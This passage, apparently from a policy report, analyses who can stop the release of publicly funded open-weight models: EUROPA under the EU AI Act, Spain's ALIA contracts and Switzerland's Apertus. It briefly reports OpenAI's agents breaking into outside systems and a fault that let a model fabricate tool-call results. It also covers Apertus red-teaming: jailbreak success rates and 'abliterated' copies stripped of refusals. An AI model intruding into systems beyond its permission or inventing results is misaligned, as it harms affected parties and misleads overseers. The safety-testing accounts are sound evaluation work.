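If Domyn does want to publish, the AI Act is the most obvious legal obstacle, and its weight depends on how much computing the training takes. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the amount is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

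A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in a dense model is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts and sends each token through only a few, so it can be very large and still take fairly little compute to train.

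The examples below all assume 15 trillion training tokens. They are illustrations and do not describe EUROPA's design.

| Model | Active parameters | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 400 billion parameters | 40 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |
| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |

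The mixture-of-experts model is nearly six times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model but takes less computing to train. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion active parameters, while one with 40 billion active parameters needs about 42 trillion tokens to cross it.

The contest rules called for a modular design, such as mixture-of-experts, because the organisers wanted efficiency. There is no sign that they were thinking of the AI Act, but their preference makes it easier for EUROPA to stay below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. So a model that the Commission describes as at the forefront of global AI might not count as a systemic-risk model under the Commission's own rules.

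The size of the prize does not settle the question either. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, so 2.5% of it would be 600. If each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, a year's work comes to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴. That is a crude estimate and leaves out EuroHPC's other supercomputers, which would add to the total, as would any computing Domyn supplies itself. The prize alone could therefore bring EUROPA near the threshold, on one side or the other. (By contrast, Domyn Edge, a small model the company released in October, is nowhere close. 葉 gives it 4 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3% of the threshold.)

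Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since Domyn has to plan the training run in advance, it may have to give notice long before there is a model to publish. According to the Act's preamble, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run.

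A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, though above the threshold, does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities, size and number of users.

### What an open licence changes

Under Article 53(2) of the Act, a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public need not keep the usual technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

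This gives the developer of a smaller model a modest reason to publish. If Domyn stayed below the threshold but withheld the weights, or gave them only to approved applicants, it would lose the exemption and have to complete the extra paperwork. Above the threshold, publishing the weights brings no such exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, sees the same incentive in Meta's decision to publish the weights of Muse Spark Open and withhold those of Muse Wonder. The effect on a public project is probably small, because the paperwork is minor compared with a contractual duty to publish. Baker worries about false claims of openness and wants a suitable body, perhaps the Commission's AI Office, to ensure that models claiming the exemption meet published criteria.

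### What Domyn would have to decide first

Article 55 also requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider in a consortium is usually the coordinator, so the Article 55 duties would most likely fall on Domyn, not Fraunhofer.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. Domyn has signed the Code, according to Trabucchi in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to systemic-risk models, comes closer to a formal withholding procedure than anything in the EU grant contracts.

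Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk and explains how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It assigns responsibility for overseeing and managing those risks to particular people or bodies within the company. Before release, it compares its test results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include not releasing the model, restricting access, or withdrawing a model already on the market, and then assess the risks again.

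The signatory also writes a model report giving its reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and an account of how it decided, including any influence from outsiders. Together the two documents provide the four parts of a formal withholding procedure: a decision-maker, a trigger, criteria and a record.

The Code has two weaknesses as a check on a public project. First, the company sets its own tiers and judges its own results, so a developer eager to publish can choose lenient tiers, although the AI Office may object. Second, the model report is normally due by the day the model goes on the market, and the AI Office has no duty to approve it first. The office could therefore receive Domyn's reasons for publishing on the day the weights are released. It sees the company's framework earlier, but the framework explains how the company makes decisions in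 general and does not contain this model's results.

By the arithmetic above, EUROPA would cross the threshold with 120 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and Domyn would then need a written process for deciding whether to publish. A version with 100 billion active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, might be about as dangerous but would fall just short of the threshold. Neither the Act nor the Code would then require such a process unless the Commission designated the model anyway.

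If Domyn applied the Code and decided not to publish, it would still have to answer to its sponsors, who demanded both open weights and full compliance with the AI Act. Domyn could argue that a refusal on safety grounds honours the contract. That argument would be strong if Domyn delayed release to fix a serious flaw, but weaker if it withheld the weights permanently when the Commission thought the risk was acceptable, particularly if it was selling access to the same model. Without seeing the contract, it is hard to say who would win.

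### How the Commission could stop a release

The Commission can also overrule a developer that wants to publish. It may demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model, itself or through appointed experts, under Article 92. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

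Article 101 allows fines for ignoring such a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR, so the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. That is a lot of money for most universities, but a company that has just raised a billion dollars could perhaps afford it.

The wording of Article 93 does not limit the power to systemic-risk models. Staying below the threshold would spare Domyn the heavier duties, but the Commission could still act against it, for example over a missing copyright policy. The article requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking the provider to reduce a risk, but not before asking for a restriction. The Commission would want good evidence anyway, because the provider could challenge the measure in court.

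It is less clear whether the Commission can act before the first upload. The Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market, so Domyn's lawyers could argue that an unpublished model has no provider and that there is nothing yet to restrict. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify clearly applies before release, and that "restrict the making available" covers a model's first release. The Commission has the better argument, because a power to restrict open weights would be nearly useless if it began only after publication.

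The procedure also takes time. The provider normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure is imposed, unless the matter is urgent. The AI Office may also begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, where companies offer changes to end an investigation without a finding against them. For EUROPA, the commitment could be to release the weights in stages or to wait for the results of outside tests. That might suit everyone better than a formal ban, but it would work only if the talks began well before the planned release.

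### What the Commission has done so far

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A release in 2027 would come after both dates.

In between, the EU amended the Act through a regulation that appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and clarified when the AI Office supervises applications whose developer also made the underlying model. The duties of model providers seem unchanged. Your AI Reference, an anonymous website, said so when it summarised the political agreement in May. Better evidence comes from the European Commission's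 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which lists the same powers for August 2026 as the original Act.

The same page describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. The AI Office nevertheless used those powers quickly, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes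 that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of the Commission using this last power on any model. It has not kept large European models offline either. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French company Mistral opened API access to its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 at the start of October and scheduled the release of its weights for the 27th. Two days after that date, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) confirmed a release. The three weeks of API access gave Mistral, and in principle the AI Office, time to notice problems while the company could still switch the model off. Domyn could also offer EUROPA through an API before releasing the weights, provided its contract allows the delay.

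### Sponsor, supplier and regulator

An institution that promotes a model, helps to equip it and then regulates it has a conflict of interest, or at least appears to. The Commission presented EUROPA as proof that Europe can match the best. Restricting the model a year later would mean admitting that its own flagship was unsafe. A regulator in that position might be slow to look for problems and might accept reassurance too easily. American critics made a similar complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

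Defenders of the arrangement can reply that separate offices handle the tasks. The AI-BOOST project ran the contest. EuroHPC, which supplies the computing time, is a separate legal entity with national representatives in its management bodies. FCT's *European Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* mentions that FCT, a research funder, represents Portugal. The AI Office enforces the Act, and the EU courts can review its fines. Governments also routinely fund organisations that they regulate, such as public hospitals, which still have to pass public inspections.

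This reply is fairly convincing for EuroHPC but much less so for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. The Commission set the office up in 2024 with units for regulation and safety, but also for innovation and for excellence in AI and robotics. Different officials may handle EUROPA as a project and as a regulated model, but they have the same superiors, which is a weaker separation than the split of 1974. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, welcomed EUROPA's victory and is also the politician responsible for the AI Office.

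The Commission seems unlikely to refuse outright to enforce the law, if only because Mistral and other rivals would complain. Favouritism would be harder to spot where the Commission has discretion, because outsiders would see little of those decisions. It could decline to designate a model that ended up just below the threshold, or accept Domyn's argument that a model just above it poses no systemic risk. It could also continue an informal dialogue with Domyn when it would have sent an American company a formal request. There is no evidence of special treatment so far, but there has been little opportunity for it because the model is not yet finished.

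Combining the roles of sponsor and regulator could even help the AI Office check how much computing EUROPA used. A developer with private data centres might understate its use, but EuroHPC knows how many hours it gave to EUROPA. If it passes that figure to the AI Office, the public part of the total will be hard to understate. Domyn could still run later stages of training on Colosseum, and the AI Office would have to ask how much computing was used there.

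Some checks do not depend on the Commission's goodwill. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, though the office need not act on it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission also runs a complaints service, open to any person or company, and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. A Fraunhofer researcher who found a serious flaw in EUROPA could use the confidential channel whatever the consortium agreement allows, but the official who received the report would work for the Commission, which chose the project.

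## ALIA: a ministry that contracts directly with a supercomputing centre

ALIA is a family of open models for Spanish and Spain's other official languages: Catalan (and Valencian), Basque and Galician. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, coordinates the work. SEDIA, the digital ministry's secretariat for digitalisation and AI, leads the initiative, according to BSC's *ALIA la primera infraestructura pública abierta y multilingüe de IA en Europa*, and provides most of the known funding. EUROPA's contract is unpublished, but much of ALIA's paperwork is in Spain's official gazette, the *Boletín Oficial del Estado* (BOE). One clause lets SEDIA choose the licence for many of the models, so it can also decline to grant an open one.

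### The models that are already public

The family began in January 2025 with a base model of 40 billion parameters, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025). Other models followed within months, including a multilingual model that analyses and classifies text. In March, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced that more than 1,000 people had taken part in a public challenge to help improve the family.

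BSC also has a family of smaller models called Salamandra, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. An official list of BSC's existing models gives their licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute them, even commercially. The list omits the 40-billion-parameter model, but BSC has promised to publish ALIA's models under the most permissive licences possible, so Apache 2.0 or something close to it is likely. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so the ministry and the centre can't end the rights of people who already have Salamandra, but they can still withhold new models and versions.

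### How the money reaches Barcelona

BOE's *Real Decreto 958/2022, de 15 de noviembre* (2022) started an earlier project, ILENIA, by authorising Red.es, a state-owned entity attached to the ministry through SEDIA, to award grants without a competition to BSC and three universities. BSC worked on Catalan, the University of Alicante on Valencian, the University of the Basque Country on Basque, and the University of Santiago de Compostela on Galician. The grants were meant to produce text collections and models that companies and public offices could use. Spanish law requires a royal decree to set the special rules for such grants, so a minister who wanted to add a restriction on publication would presumably have to persuade the cabinet to pass another decree.

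ALIA's terms are easier to change, because SEDIA funds BSC through resolutions it issues itself. One payment of €4 million went towards developing and aligning multilingual models, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Resolución por la que se admite parcialmente a solicitud de acceso* (2025). In August 2024 SEDIA granted another €8.4 million for language technology. That December it added €40.4 million for a wider programme that also covers supercomputing and support for companies, as BOE's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026) records.

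On 9 March 2026 SEDIA amended the August 2024 resolution to give the project until 30 June. Sixteen days later BSC and its university partners changed their agreement to match, according to BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026). SEDIA might be able to add a condition on releases in the same way. It is unclear whether BSC would have to consent, because the August 2024 resolution does not seem to be public. That resolution is the most important missing document, because it could require SEDIA's approval for every upload or not cover uploads at all.

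The best public evidence is the agreement that BSC signed on 2 June 2025 with those three universities and the University of Jaén, printed in BOE's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (2025). It divides €7.7 million of the August 2024 money among the five institutions. The ministry did not sign it, but the five promised to comply with SEDIA's resolution. The agreement covers text collections, speech models and small language models for fields such as law and medicine. The 40-billion-parameter base model is not among the deliverables, so different terms may apply to it. But the agreement refers to the funder's requirements for the transfer of rights, which suggests that SEDIA's other payments to BSC carry similar terms.

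### Owning a model without the right to license it

Under clause 12 of the June 2025 agreement, whoever develops a result owns it, but the five institutions assign the exploitation rights exclusively to SEDIA, worldwide and without a time limit. SEDIA decides how to license the results. The developers keep an irrevocable licence, but only for academic work and non-commercial research.

BSC can therefore own a model without having the right to publish it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The European Commission's standard grant agreement does not give it a comparable power to prevent publication.

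There are exceptions for results that infringe other people's rights and for results affected by open-source licences, whose own rules then apply. BSC might invoke the open-source exception for a new model built on Salamandra, but it would gain little, because Salamandra's Apache 2.0 licence lets developers put different terms on their modified versions or keep them private. A "viral" licence such as GPLv3 would help BSC more, since anyone who distributes a modified version must license it on the same terms, but the agreement bans material under such licences where it would affect the results. The drafters probably wanted to keep the models attractive to business, but the ban also protects SEDIA's power to withhold them.

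Other people's licences could still limit SEDIA's choice. The partners' list of existing material includes Santiago's Llama-3.1-Carballo, under the permissive MIT licence. From its name, it appears to derive from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a more restrictive licence. If so, Meta's conditions would also apply to anything the partners built on Santiago's model.

Clause 12 is incomplete as a formal withholding procedure. It names SEDIA as the decision-maker but provides no trigger for a review, no criteria, and no requirement to record a decision or give reasons.

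The partners owe each other a duty to keep the information they exchange confidential until five years after the agreement ends, unless the partners concerned consent in writing to its disclosure. This seems to cover unpublished weights, so a university that received some from BSC could not upload them without that consent.

They also adopted DESCA's publication rules, which require 45 days' notice and allow a delay of up to 90 days after a valid objection. The rules probably apply until the end of June 2027, a year after the project ends. SEDIA is not a partner, so it cannot object under these rules, but it has little need to. The rules also don't require SEDIA to give notice if it publishes a model itself, so a university's objection is weaker against the ministry than against BSC.

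### Two monitoring committees

Law 40/2015, which regulates Spain's public sector, requires agreements between public bodies to include a mechanism for monitoring the work and settling disputes. ALIA has two committees for this purpose, one under the June 2025 agreement and one under a broader governance agreement, published in BOE's *Resolución de 10 de junio de 2025* (2025). The governance agreement assigns tasks to fifteen institutions but transfers no money.

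| | June 2025 agreement | Governance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | BSC and four universities | The digital and culture ministries, the AI supervision agency AESIA, BSC, the same four universities, the Cervantes Institute, a foundation from La Rioja and five language academies |
| Chair | BSC | The digital minister |
| Decisions | BSC decides after hearing the others | Majority vote, with a casting vote for the minister |
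| Regular meetings | Every three months | Every six months |

The first committee's members are supposed to be equal, but BSC has "executive and decision-making" functions, on the grounds that it receives the grant. The committee settles questions of interpretation, so it could consider whether an open-source licence "affects" a particular model. It also defines the content of the deliverables, and could perhaps specify that a model must be on a public website to count as delivered. But it has no power over SEDIA's choice of licence, and the ministry has no seat on it.

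The second committee's remit comes closer to covering release decisions. Under the governance agreement, BSC must coordinate models "published with the most permissive licences possible", while respecting the law on data rights. The committee decides how to interpret and carry out such commitments but cannot change their content. It could therefore probably approve a three-month delay while BSC investigated a copyright complaint. A decision never to publish would be hard to call an interpretation of a duty to publish, so it would need an amendment, which all fifteen signatories would have to accept.

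This committee may no longer exist. The agreement lasts two years unless the parties extend it, and the BOE dates the signing to 9 April 2025. But the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) reported in May 2024 that the fifteen members had already signed and were holding their first meeting. Without an extension, the agreement would have expired in 2026 if the two years began that spring, or would last until 2027 if they began in 2025. The later date seems more likely, because such agreements take effect only once they are entered in a state register, which should happen within days of signing and shortly before publication in the BOE.

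### The state as owner

BSC is a consortium in which the Spanish state has a 60% share, the Catalan government (the Generalitat) 30% and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia 10%. All three fund the centre under an agreement that they updated in BOE's *Resolución de 9 de diciembre de 2025* (2025). Ara's *The Government allocates 57 million euros to finance the Barcelona Supercomputing Center* (2025) reported €57.2 million in funding under the update.

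A governing council runs the consortium. In February 2025 it reappointed the director, Mateo Valero, who signs agreements on the centre's behalf. The centre's statutes would show how the owners' votes are counted and whether the council can give orders about a particular model. Nothing in the published agreements indicates that the council approves releases. But if votes are proportional to shares, the state could probably decide most matters, and the council might not reappoint a director who ignored it.

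The science ministry represents the state as an owner on the council, and BSC is formally attached to it, but the digital ministry, which includes SEDIA, pays for ALIA. A digital minister who wanted the council to stop a release would first have to persuade the science minister. If they disagreed, the prime minister might have to decide. The Generalitat could also object, especially to withholding a Catalan model, but with a 30% share it might lose a vote.

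### If the ministry wants to stop an upload

One of BSC's tasks under the June 2025 agreement is a speech synthesiser for Spanish and Catalan. Suppose BSC plans to upload a new version on a Friday under Apache 2.0. On the Monday before, a ministry official learns that fraudsters could use it to imitate people's voices, and SEDIA wants to stop the release.

SEDIA can tell BSC in writing that it has not approved a licence for the new version. BSC then has no right to offer the weights under Apache 2.0. BSC could argue that publication is part of its academic work, but its reserved licence covers its own research and does not clearly allow it to share the model, even with other researchers. SEDIA can also point out that BSC works on the project under the ministry's "responsibility and direction", and instruct it to wait.

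BSC's best reply is that the minister signed the governance agreement, which calls for the most permissive licences possible. SEDIA would answer that a licence is possible only if the rights holder grants it. That answer is probably enough to justify a delay, but it is less convincing as a defence of a permanent ban, which would leave little of the commitment to publish.

SEDIA's financial leverage is weaker than its legal right. The agreement's grounds for repayment include missed milestones, missing paperwork and money spent on other things, but not publishing without permission. The funded work was also due to end in June 2026. SEDIA could still threaten to withhold future grants, which BSC would take seriously.

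BSC still has the files and could upload them on Friday anyway. SEDIA could then go to the administrative courts and ask the hosting site to remove the page. It would have a stronger case than Stability AI had over Stable Diffusion, because a published clause assigns it the rights. People who had downloaded the synthesiser might not have a valid licence, since BSC can't grant rights it doesn't hold, but they would still have a working copy. A public centre would probably avoid such a dispute.

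### If the centre wants to hold a model back

Suppose the minister wants to present the synthesiser at a conference, but BSC thinks it is unsafe. SEDIA can license the model to anyone without BSC's permission, but it does not have the files, so it cannot upload them.

The agreement is not entirely clear about whether BSC must hand over the models. It counts them as deliverables, but it only requires BSC to send SEDIA paperwork showing that it did the work and spent the money properly. The programs that collect training data must be on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but the agreement has no such requirement for the models. The related milestone in Spain's EU-funded recovery plan requires BSC to finish the work but does not require publication. BSC could therefore argue that a finished, well-documented model on its own disks is enough to keep the grant. SEDIA would rely on its exclusive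 rights, its power of direction and the promise of permissive licences, and would probably win in the end. BSC could not use the confidentiality clause against a valid government order, because the clause makes an exception for such orders.

BSC would have a stronger objection based on data rights. The transfer of rights to SEDIA does not cover results that infringe the rights of others, and the duty to publish is subject to the law on data. But some suppliers will have little to complain about. Fundació Bofill, for example, declares in its agreement to provide Catalan texts to BSC that it has the necessary permissions. The agreement also states that BSC licenses the resulting models as permissively as possible.

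Neither agreement has a similar exception for dangerous models, so BSC would have a stronger case for withholding a model over a copyright problem than over the risk that fraudsters would use it. Under the governance agreement, AESIA must evaluate the foundation models against the EU's AI rules, but a release does not have to wait for the result. BSC could raise safety concerns with AESIA, but the agency's chair is also the head of SEDIA, the official in charge of this ministry project. BSC could also ask for a meeting of the governance committee if one other member joined the request, but the minister would chair it.

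## Apertus: a release decided inside two Swiss federal universities

Apertus is an open language model from two Swiss federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which can also process images and sound, on 24 July 2026.

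No Swiss ministry is known to have a contract for Apertus like the one that lets Spain's digital ministry license many of ALIA's models. Support came from CSCS, which provided more than 10 million hours of processor time, and from the ETH Board, which supervises both universities. Partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom also contributed, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. CSCS is part of ETH Zurich, according to GGBA's *EPFL and ETHZ unite to establish the “Swiss AI Initiative”* (2023). The main funders are therefore a unit of one developer and the supervisor of both, so the power to withhold the weights depends mostly on how the universities are governed.

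### From the project team to the federal government

Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, professors at EPFL, lead the project with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. They work within the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint research programme of the two universities. According to the Initiative's *Organization* page, its steering committee sets the strategy and allocates resources. An older Initiative page adds that the committee oversees the project and appoints the scientific leads. Neither page mentions approving releases, but a committee with these powers could presumably tell the leads to wait.

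It would not be a very independent check, because Jaggi and Bosselut are two of the committee's six voting members. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the new version, lists two more, Ana Klimovic and Andreas Krause, as advisers. The other two voting members have no credited part in the model.

The universities have three votes each on the committee, whose page gives no rule for breaking a tie. A tie would block a release that needs the committee's approval, but allow one that the committee has to vote to stop. The Swiss National AI Institute, which the universities set up for their joint work on large models, could have the same problem. Its supervisory and management bodies also have equal numbers from each university, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

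The two university presidents are the next level up. The ETH Act, the federal law on these institutions, makes each university a separate legal entity that runs its own affairs under its president. Each president can give instructions only to employees of their own university. If the president of ETH Zurich ordered a release stopped, the order would apply to Schlag and CSCS but not to Jaggi or Bosselut. Unless EPFL's president agreed, the EPFL professors could upload any copy they had. It is not public who controls the project's Hugging Face account.

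CSCS has an observer on the steering committee but no vote. Like any computing centre, it has leverage mainly while a model is in training. For about two weeks during work on version 1.5, another project needed the whole supercomputer, and the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends. Xu and colleagues report that the team also trained the larger model on half the planned data to free the machine for the next Apertus.

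The ETH Board appoints professors, distributes federal money and supervises the universities, whose presidents are among its members. It could intervene most easily if a release would break the law. Otherwise, an order about one model would be unusual, because the board's powers mainly concern strategy and budgets. Above the board, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, sets objectives for the universities every four years and appoints their presidents. The universities fall under the economics and education minister's department, but the ETH Act gives that minister no obvious right to veto a publication.

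The constitution lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issue emergency orders against a serious and imminent threat to security without waiting for a specific law. In 2007 it used its constitutional powers to have nuclear-weapon plans from a criminal investigation destroyed. It could therefore probably forbid the release of a model that gave real help with such a weapon, but it would struggle to justify the same order for a model that only embarrassed a minister.

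### Who may license the weights

Article 36 of the ETH Act gives the universities the exclusive right to use computer programs that their employees write as part of their jobs. It also gives them most other rights in employees' results, such as patents. Employees keep the copyright in their other works, such as articles and books.

It is uncertain which of these categories covers model weights. If weights count as a computer program, the universities may license them. If they are some other intangible asset outside copyright, the universities again have the better claim. The researchers would have their own claim only if weights were a copyright work of the same kind as an article, which seems unlikely because a machine calculates the numbers. For the same reason, possibly nobody has copyright in them. Users would then hardly need the permission granted by the Apache licence, and anyone who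 wanted to withhold the weights would have to rely on contracts, employment and control of the files.

If copyright does apply, the universities probably share it. Under Swiss law, joint authors need everyone's consent to use a work unless they have agreed otherwise, but none may refuse in bad faith. One university could therefore block an open licence over a documented safety problem, but not out of annoyance with the other. The announcements of both versions credit the three institutions together without identifying which is the licensor, and any licensing agreement between them does not seem to be public.

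People from the universities of Zurich and Bern and several other institutions also contributed to version 1.5, and EPFL says students helped develop the first version. The ETH Act's rule on employees does not cover people employed elsewhere or students who are not employees. A careful project would have had them sign over their rights or agree to the licence.

Each university's internal rules determine whether its president must personally approve a licence. Universities commonly let a professor choose an open licence once the technology-transfer office has checked whether anyone else holds rights in the work. If ETH Zurich and EPFL do the same, the project leads could ordinarily decide to publish the weights without their presidents' approval. A president who wanted to stop the release would have to intervene before the upload, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable.

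### Checks on the first version

Many of the precautions for the first version came before training. Since users can strip out safety training, the developers thought it better to keep harmful or disputed material out of the data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe three filters:

- Opt-outs. Websites can tell automated programs to stay away in a file called robots.txt. The team collected these files in January 2025 from the sites that contributed most text, and removed pages that the sites now closed to AI companies, even if an older crawl had collected them legitimately. This cost about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. A site without an accessible file counted as willing.
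- Personal data. A program replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It was not designed to catch a name or a medical history in an ordinary sentence.
- Toxic text. For nine languages, the team removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic, though it exempted some datasets.

They also changed the training method so that the model would not memorise its sources. A model normally learns from predicting every token. The "Goldfish" method skips about 2% of the tokens, so a model that tries to recite a passage should go wrong at the gaps. To test this, the team planted passages from public-domain books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and later prompted the model with their openings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its continuations and the real text averaged about 0.18, no higher than for unfamiliar books.

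Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. The method uses the preceding 50 tokens to choose each gap, so a different line break can move the gaps, and the model can piece together the full text from several copies. The same might happen with a widely copied news story, which would matter more in court.

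The safety results were mixed. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time against the smaller model and 31.9% against the larger one. Most successful attacks used prompts written to trick the model. The developers had decided not to work on resistance to such prompts and left that defence to whoever ran the model. They also tested by hand whether the models would help with weapons, medical disinformation, false claims about private people or propaganda in less common languages.

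Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that none of the problems they found in the manual tests "would have warranted the delay of the model release". This implies that some results would have justified a delay. But there seems to be no public list of such results that was fixed before the tests, and the name of the person who would have ordered a delay doesn't seem to be public either.

### Version 1.5 and the missing decision-maker

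The process for version 1.5 was much closer to a formal withholding procedure. Xu and colleagues write that a single risk could block the release if it was both likely and serious. The team had to test every release candidate by hand. A full report and a recommendation from the safety and security lead were then submitted to inform a decision on whether to release.

The published account calls this evaluation "blocking", which could mean that nobody may publish until the tests are finished, or that a bad result must stop publication. The first would only delay publication, while the second would give the safety lead something like a veto. But a recommendation that "informs" a decision suggests that another person or body, which the account does not name, makes the final decision.

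By the definition used here, the procedure has a trigger, criteria and a record. The criteria are secret because publishing them could help people with bad intentions, and the record is available on request. ALIA, by contrast, has a named decision-maker but no trigger, criteria or record.

The tests were fairly demanding. The team tested the ordinary models alongside "abliterated" copies, from which it had removed the tendency to refuse. These copies show what a determined user could get after downloading the weights. The team tested in English, German, French and Italian, and also in Serbian to see whether safety held up in a less common language with a different alphabet.

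Three outside organisations also had early access. The company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the model's hacking skills, the Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory examined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The last two belong to the defence ministry, but there is no sign that the ministry could veto the release. They took part as experts, though a warning from Spiez Laboratory would have been difficult to ignore.

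The abliterated models produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none was sufficient for building a weapon at home or added to what is already on the web. The team had assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, which ruled out biological and nuclear weapons from the start. That assumption is reasonable for a model of this size but would need to be reconsidered for a more capable Apertus.

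Several of the other decisions give an idea of the unpublished criteria:

| Area | What the testers found | Why the release went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Limited usefulness to an attacker | Well below other common open-weight models |
| Health advice | Warnings about harmful advice, except in the less common language | Better than other common open-weight models |
| Claims about private people | Mostly refusals, with weaker results in the less common language | Better than other common open-weight models |

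The team seems to have asked whether Apertus would make things worse than they already were. This is a sensible question, since withholding a model protects nobody if a more dangerous one is easy to get. But because the comparison is with popular models, Apertus could become more dangerous as they do and still meet the standard.

The team also went ahead with the release despite missing test results. It had planned to use a benchmark on how people relate to AI systems but did not finish adding it in time. It left out its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it was not sure they measured the right thing. HarmBench covered part of that subject, and attacks on that benchmark succeeded 26.5% of the time against the smaller model and 29.1% against the larger one. Xu and colleagues say the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability.

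Early access also made the weights harder to withhold. A month before the release, 15 organisations received them to check that they would run properly. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model invent the results of its tool calls, and the team corrected it. But if the safety lead had then recommended against publication, the project would have had to get all 15 organisations to delete their copies, or at least keep them private. It is unknown whether they had signed anything that required this.

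Users must now accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models from Hugging Face. This gives the project a record of their agreement and a way to send them updates. The project does not appear to screen applicants, so this is hardly controlled access. The Apache 2.0 license also lets anyone who has the weights pass them on to people who may never see the policy.

### Legal grounds for stopping a release

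| Ground | Who could act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The federal data protection commissioner | Showing that the weights contain personal data or reveal it |
| Copyright | A publisher or author, through a civil court | The exception for scientific research |
| Export control | The economics ministry's trade office, SECO | Model weights are not an obvious controlled item |
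| Research ethics | A university ethics committee | Its remit is mainly research on people |

Data protection is probably the strongest of these. The commissioner can order a federal body to change or stop its processing of personal data, and the two universities count as federal bodies. They could rely on special rules for research, but under those rules published results should not identify anyone. If a tester could get the model to reproduce a patient's medical history, the commissioner would have a good case for a delay. If the model only made up a story about a real person, it would be harder to argue that the weights contained that person's data. Version 1.5 comes with a channel for data-protection requests, but a request made after the release cannot change the copies people already have.

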